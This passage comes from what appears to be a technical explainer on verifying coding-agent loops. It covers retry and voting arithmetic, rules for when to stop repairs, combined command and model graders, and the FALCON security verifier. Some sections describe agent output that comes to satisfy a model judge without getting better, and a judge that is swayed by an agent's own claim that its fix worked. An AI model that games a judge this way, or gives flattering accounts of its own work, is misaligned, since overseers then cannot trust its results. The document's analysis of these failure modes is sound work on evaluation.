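A judge that varies from run to run has the opposite problem, because running it again may eventually produce the wanted answer. Suppose faulty code fails its tests in 80% of runs, depending on timing. A harness that allows three tries and accepts any pass will accept this code in 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of cases, compared with 20% for a single try. The same policy helps when flaky tests fail correct code. The suite from the earlier section that wrongly fails 39% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Jarmak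 warns that a pipeline which retries until it passes, without recording the attempts, selects for work that passed by chance.

A majority vote is safer than accepting work if any one call passes it, but it removes only errors that vary between calls. If three calls each accept faulty work with probability 0.2 and err independently, the majority accepts it with probability 0.104. If the three always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.2. In the overclaiming study described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 was so consistent that extra votes from it on the same record would rarely change the result. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models how to divide computing effort between making attempts and checking them, and accounts for the correlation between repeated calls.

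The agent also revises its work in response to the judge's feedback, so later versions may satisfy the judge without getting better. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on CWEval, a set of 119 programming tasks with security risks. GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds, guided by one of four security checks, while hidden tests measured whether the programs both worked and resisted attacks. The table shows the change in percentage points from the first round to the fifth.

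| Check that guided the repairs | Programs the check called secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, which attacks the program and examines what happens | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a program that analyses source code by fixed rules | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that reads the source code | +16.0 | no gain |
| A model that writes security tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

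By the fifth round, the model that read source code approved many more programs, but the share that passed the hidden tests had not risen. It fell by 1.7 points, a difference of two tasks that may be chance. FALCON, the researchers' own system, also reported a larger gain than it made on the hidden tests, but most of that gain was real.

### A limit on false first acceptances

A harness could require stronger evidence before accepting a proposal. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes a procedure that keeps the expected share of wrong proposals among those accepted below a level the user chooses, such as 5%. If the loop stops after accepting one proposal, this limits the chance that the accepted proposal is wrong.

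The procedure needs records of past runs in which someone has labelled every proposal right or wrong. At each turn, it compares the verifier's recent scores with the scores that wrong proposals received at the same turn in those runs. The comparison produces an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching an e-value of 200, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. In a simplified version with ten turns, accepting only at 200 or above limits the total chance of a false acceptance to 10/200, or 5%.

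That threshold is hard to reach. The e-value can't exceed the number of wrong proposals on record for that turn plus one, so reaching 200 requires at least 199 wrong proposals. A plain pass or fail is also weak evidence. A judge with a = 0.05 and r = 0.1 passes finished work 18 times as often as unfinished work, so a single pass supports an e-value of at most about 18. The full procedure uses more labelled runs to relax the threshold as far as the limit allows, and it can consider several recent scores together.

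The guarantee holds no matter how the generator adapts within a run, which is its main advantage over the formula above. But Hegazy and colleagues assume that the past runs and the new one are independent and come from the same distribution, so a team that switches to a new model or a different kind of project can no longer rely on its old records. The limit is also a share of all runs, including those that never accept anything. If only 20% of runs end in an acceptance, a 5% limit allows a quarter of those acceptances to be wrong. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and protein design, so its performance on code is unknown.

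### When another repair does harm

A false rejection sends correct work back for repair, and the repair may break it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes loops of checking and repair with four rates. Two are the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. The other two are the chance g that a repair fixes faulty work and the chance d that it damages correct work.

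If b is the current probability that the work is correct, another repair adds (1 − b)g to it on average and takes away bd. Repair therefore helps only while

b < g / (g + d)

With g = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the loop should stop once the work is at least 75% likely to be correct. Suppose the judge has a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, and the agent gets half of such tasks right. An acceptance raises b from 50% to 82%, so the loop should stop. A rejection lowers it to 11%, so a repair is worthwhile. But if the agent gets 98% of such tasks right, the work is still 86% likely to be correct after a rejection, so another repair would be more likely to break it than fix it.

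Wu and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from repeated votes on the same work, and the repair rates from up to 300 labelled examples. They tested the resulting rule, VRR-Stop, on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. They deliberately gave the model mismatched prompts as a stress test.

| Stopping rule | Correct final answers | Average number of repairs |
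|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most of eight votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

Repairs turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point in 55% of the problems, and the judge's majority verdict accepted 24% of these changes. VRR-Stop avoided most of the damage, but its lead over making no repairs is within the margin of error. Even with a much more discriminating judge, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 9.7% over the fixed five rounds.

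The stress test shows that the right number of repairs depends on how often repairs succeed and how often they do damage, and a fixed limit on rounds takes neither into account. The test's numbers don't predict what happens to coding agents. In a favourable setting with the same small model, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir found that coding agents seldom ended with a wrong patch after reaching a correct one.

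VRR-Stop treats repeated votes on the same work as independent, which Wu and colleagues call an approximation. It also fails when the judge can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With a Llama model as judge, accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without repair. A simpler rule kept accuracy at 79.3% by replacing the current answer only if the new one received at least five more of the eight votes.

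### Requiring two acceptances

Suppose a harness ends the loop only when both a command and a grader model accept, and each has a = 0.2 and r = 0.1.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Both must accept, identical errors | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Either may accept, independent errors | 0.36 | 0.01 |

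If the errors are independent, the second judge catches 80% of the faults that the first one misses. When 30% of the work they judge is finished, adding the second judge then raises the share of acceptances that are right from 66% to 90%. In a loop with s = 0.1, it lowers the share of acceptances that are false from two thirds to 31%. If the errors coincide, the second judge adds cost without catching any more faults.

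Real judges usually fall between these extremes. The combined false-acceptance rate is the first judge's rate multiplied by the second's rate on the faulty work that the first accepted. If the grader accepts half the faults that the command misses, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A team can estimate the second rate by running the grader on past work that passed the command but later proved faulty. The grader's accuracy on ordinary work is a poor substitute, because obvious faults raise it and the command would have caught many of those anyway.

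The combined rate can also be lower than 0.04, because two judges that miss different kinds of fault are more useful together than two independent ones. For example, a command may catch crashes that a reader would overlook, while a grader may catch missing requirements that have no test.

Each additional check can reject correct work. Ten checks that each wrongly reject 2% of correct work will together reject about 18% of it if their errors are independent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a suite of verifiers for programming tasks. Of these, 24 caused the verifiers to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They found some defects by asking whether any program could reach the required threshold.

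A fault in the harness can affect several checks at once. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the harness called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the reference implementation. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. Running each check on work known to be correct would expose such a fault before an agent uses turns trying to fix correct code.

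### Shared evidence

Two judges tend to make the same mistake when they rely on the same evidence. If a harness combines a test command with the `/goal` grader, both depend on the same tests. If no test uses an invalid date, neither judge has a result for that case. Adding a second transcript grader, even one from another company, doesn't supply the missing result.

If the working model misreads a requirement, the error can also affect both verdicts. The command may run a test that enforces the misreading, and the model's explanation of that test may lead the grader to accept the work.

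In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found signs of this influence in a model they had trained to judge coding agents' work. The judge picked a correct patch for 42.8% of issues when it saw the full transcript and the patch, and for 37.6% when it saw only the patch, although only the patch determines whether the issue is fixed. In one failed run that the judge accepted, the passages it attended to most included the agent's statement that the fix worked. The transcript helped overall, but a judge that relies on it depends partly on how the agent describes its own work and will share some of the agent's mistakes.

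A harness can reduce this overlap by giving the judges different material. For example, the command can run tests written before the code, while the grader receives the request and the running program but no transcript.

### Running code and reading it

Jain and colleagues also compared judges that execute code with judges that only read it. Their coding model made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and a judge picked one. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of issues, so no judge could score higher than that.

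| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Existing tests and newly generated tests | 43.7% |
| A trained model that reads the transcript and patch | 42.8% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |

The two methods had similar scores but different weaknesses. Tests often couldn't distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many of the others didn't reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct solution. For a small group of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The trained model could rank patches that had passed the same number of tests, because it gave each one a score between 0 and 1, but confident language could influence its scores.

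The combined method first kept the patches that the model rated highest, then removed those that did worst on the existing tests. It ranked the rest by how many generated tests they passed, using the model's score to break ties. Adding the initial filter by model score raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute this gain to there being fewer bad patches for the toxic tests to promote. Without the generated tests, the result was 47.4%.

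In a loop, the judge has to decide whether one piece of work is good enough to stop, which is harder than choosing the best of 26 patches. The combined method picks a patch even when all 26 are wrong. Partly for this reason, *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a model verifier needs accurate, well-calibrated scores as well as a good ranking. The coding model in R2E-Gym is also weak by current standards, so the percentages are out of date, but the result still shows that two judges of about equal quality can correct each other's errors when their weaknesses differ.

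A later paper, *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026), kept the same sequence but reports that checking 16 candidates from a newer open model took about 1.05 million tokens per task, compared with 850,000 to generate them. Most of the checking tokens were used to have a model reread every transcript. *LatentSift* replaced that first pass with a filter that uses the coding model's internal states, which cut verification tokens by 62% and resolved about as many issues. Users of commercial models don't normally have access to the internal states the filter requires.

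### A practical order

When a loop checks one piece of work at a time, the cheapest sensible order is usually to run the command first, then ask a grader about requirements that no command covers, and leave the remaining questions to a person. If both the command and the grader must accept the same version, their order changes the cost but not the verdict. With s = 0.1, a command with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1 accepts 27% of turns, so the grader has to check only those.

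For the `--since` task, the harness could proceed as follows:

1. It runs the tests. If any fail, it returns the output to the agent without calling a grader.
2. If they pass, it gives a grader the request and the tests, and asks which requirements have no test.
3. The grader names the error for an invalid date, runs the report with `--since 2026-02-30` and sees the complete report.
4. The harness sends this result to the agent and adds a test for the case, so that the command covers it from then on.
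5. After the agent's next edit, the harness runs the whole command again, because the earlier pass applied to older code.

The third step can still go wrong, but each fault the grader finds becomes a permanent test. Somebody should check each new test against the request, because otherwise a grader's mistake would become permanent too.

A person has to make the choices that the request doesn't settle, such as whether a date begins at midnight local time. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes a case where the open question was whether to make a change at all. He asked an agent to compare his project with its competitors and draft changes that would close the gaps. He read the research and almost published the changes before looking at them closely. They would have made the project more complicated for users, for little benefit in his view, and a test suite would not have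 detected that problem.

#### Verifiers that can answer "uncertain"

A command can make this division of work explicit if it has a third answer besides pass and fail. FALCON, the system that Le and colleagues built, works this way. A model writes probes, which are scripts that attack the program but contain no expected result. A filter rejects any probe that never reaches the program or that fakes the damage itself. The remaining probes run in an isolated environment, and a verifier examines the record of what happened:

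1. If the program crashed from a memory error, the verdict is "insecure".
2. If one of 21 fixed rules finds a sign of a successful attack, the verdict is also "insecure".
3. If the record contains nothing suspicious, the verdict is "secure".
4. Otherwise the verdict is "uncertain", and a model reads the record and decides.

Each "insecure" verdict from the first two steps is therefore based on something that happened during the run, while "secure" means only that the probes exposed no violation. If the filter rejects every probe, FALCON reports that it has no evidence instead of passing the program.

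Le and colleagues measured the verifier on inputs whose correct verdicts they knew. A false acceptance here means calling an insecure result secure.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Crash check only | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| Crash check and fixed rules | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Both, with GPT-5.2 for uncertain cases | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2 reads every record | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the source code | 28.1% | 50.4% |
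| CodeQL | 66.4% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.2 produced too many false rejections when it read every record. In the combined system, it read only the uncertain ones, so it removed most of the remaining false acceptances and added few false rejections. The combination cost about 13% as much as having the model read everything. The error rates apply only when the verifier already has a suitable attack to examine, so they exclude vulnerabilities that the probes fail to trigger. When the team added FALCON to agents working on whole repositories, the share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

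How to treat an uncertain verdict depends on which error would do more harm. During repairs, Le and colleagues send uncertain verdicts to the model, because an unresolved verdict would waste a round. When they use the verifier to train a coding model, they count "uncertain" as no violation, because repeated false alarms would train the model to write overly defensive code. An unattended coding loop usually has more reason to treat "uncertain" as "not accepted yet", since an acceptance ends the run.

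### Fixed checks or judgment of intent

Developers disagree about which kind of judge should have the final say. Those who want deterministic checks wherever possible point out that such a check gives the same answer on the same code, that a person can trace the answer to a rule, and that a confident summary can't change it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* ranks verification on five levels:

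| Level | Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic check | Exit code, exact expected output |
| 2 | Rule applied to the text | Linter, required file format |
| 3 | Delayed result from real use | Tests, deployment, a customer's response |
| 4 | Model as judge | Score against a rubric |
| 5 | Human checkpoint | A person's approval |

The paper advises using the highest level available and never treating a model's opinion as a deterministic result. If a model has to judge, the paper recommends using a different model from the one that did the work. Its author classified 50 published loops by hand; 35 relied mainly on the first two levels, 11 on a model and one on a person. These counts show what people publish as good practice, but they don't measure how often the loops reach the right verdict.

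The levels rank checks by how objective and immediate they are, not by how much they cover. A test suite that never tries an invalid date still ranks near the top, while the person who would notice the omission ranks at the bottom. Tests are on level 3, although a fast local test run returns an exit code like any level 1 check.

Sarkar, in *Loop engineering without verification is just automation*, also argues for a deterministic final gate, run after a model's critique. He says a model reviewing another model's work can amount to "two optimists agreeing". Sarkar is a marketing manager at Sonar, which sells SonarQube, a code analyser of the kind he recommends for the gate. His argument that passing tests reveal nothing about security or maintainability is reasonable, but it also promotes his employer's product. The results for CodeQL, a different analyser, don't measure SonarQube, but they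 show that a reproducible check can still be wrong most of the time about the faults that matter.

Sarkar's arrangement also makes the model's opinion advisory. The critique may improve the draft, but if the agent ignores it, the gate alone decides, and it will accept a draft that omits a requirement no test covers. The lower false-acceptance rate calculated earlier requires a grader that can reject the draft.

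The opposing view is that only a model or a person can judge whether the code does what the user meant. A fixed check enforces conditions already written down, whereas a grader can compare the request with those conditions and look for what they leave out. Osmani gives the example of an agent that measures a page's speed only on desktop computers when the user cares about phones. The measurement may be correct and the check may pass, but a separate reviewer can notice that phones weren't tested. He adds that the `/goal` evaluator isn't such a reviewer.

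Companies that sell models have a commercial interest in model grading, because they charge for every grader call. Anthropic's advice to use command hooks for production work goes against that interest.

Fixed checks have practical drawbacks too. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running code can require a separate environment for each project and may give sparse or brittle results, while judging code without running it is easier to set up but less reliable and sometimes sensitive to style. Both methods also require someone or something to interpret the request. For a fixed check, a person or model does this when writing the test, and others can review the interpretation before the loop starts. A grader interprets the request again at every verdict, so it can respond to a problem nobody foresaw, but its interpretation can also change from one turn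 to the next.
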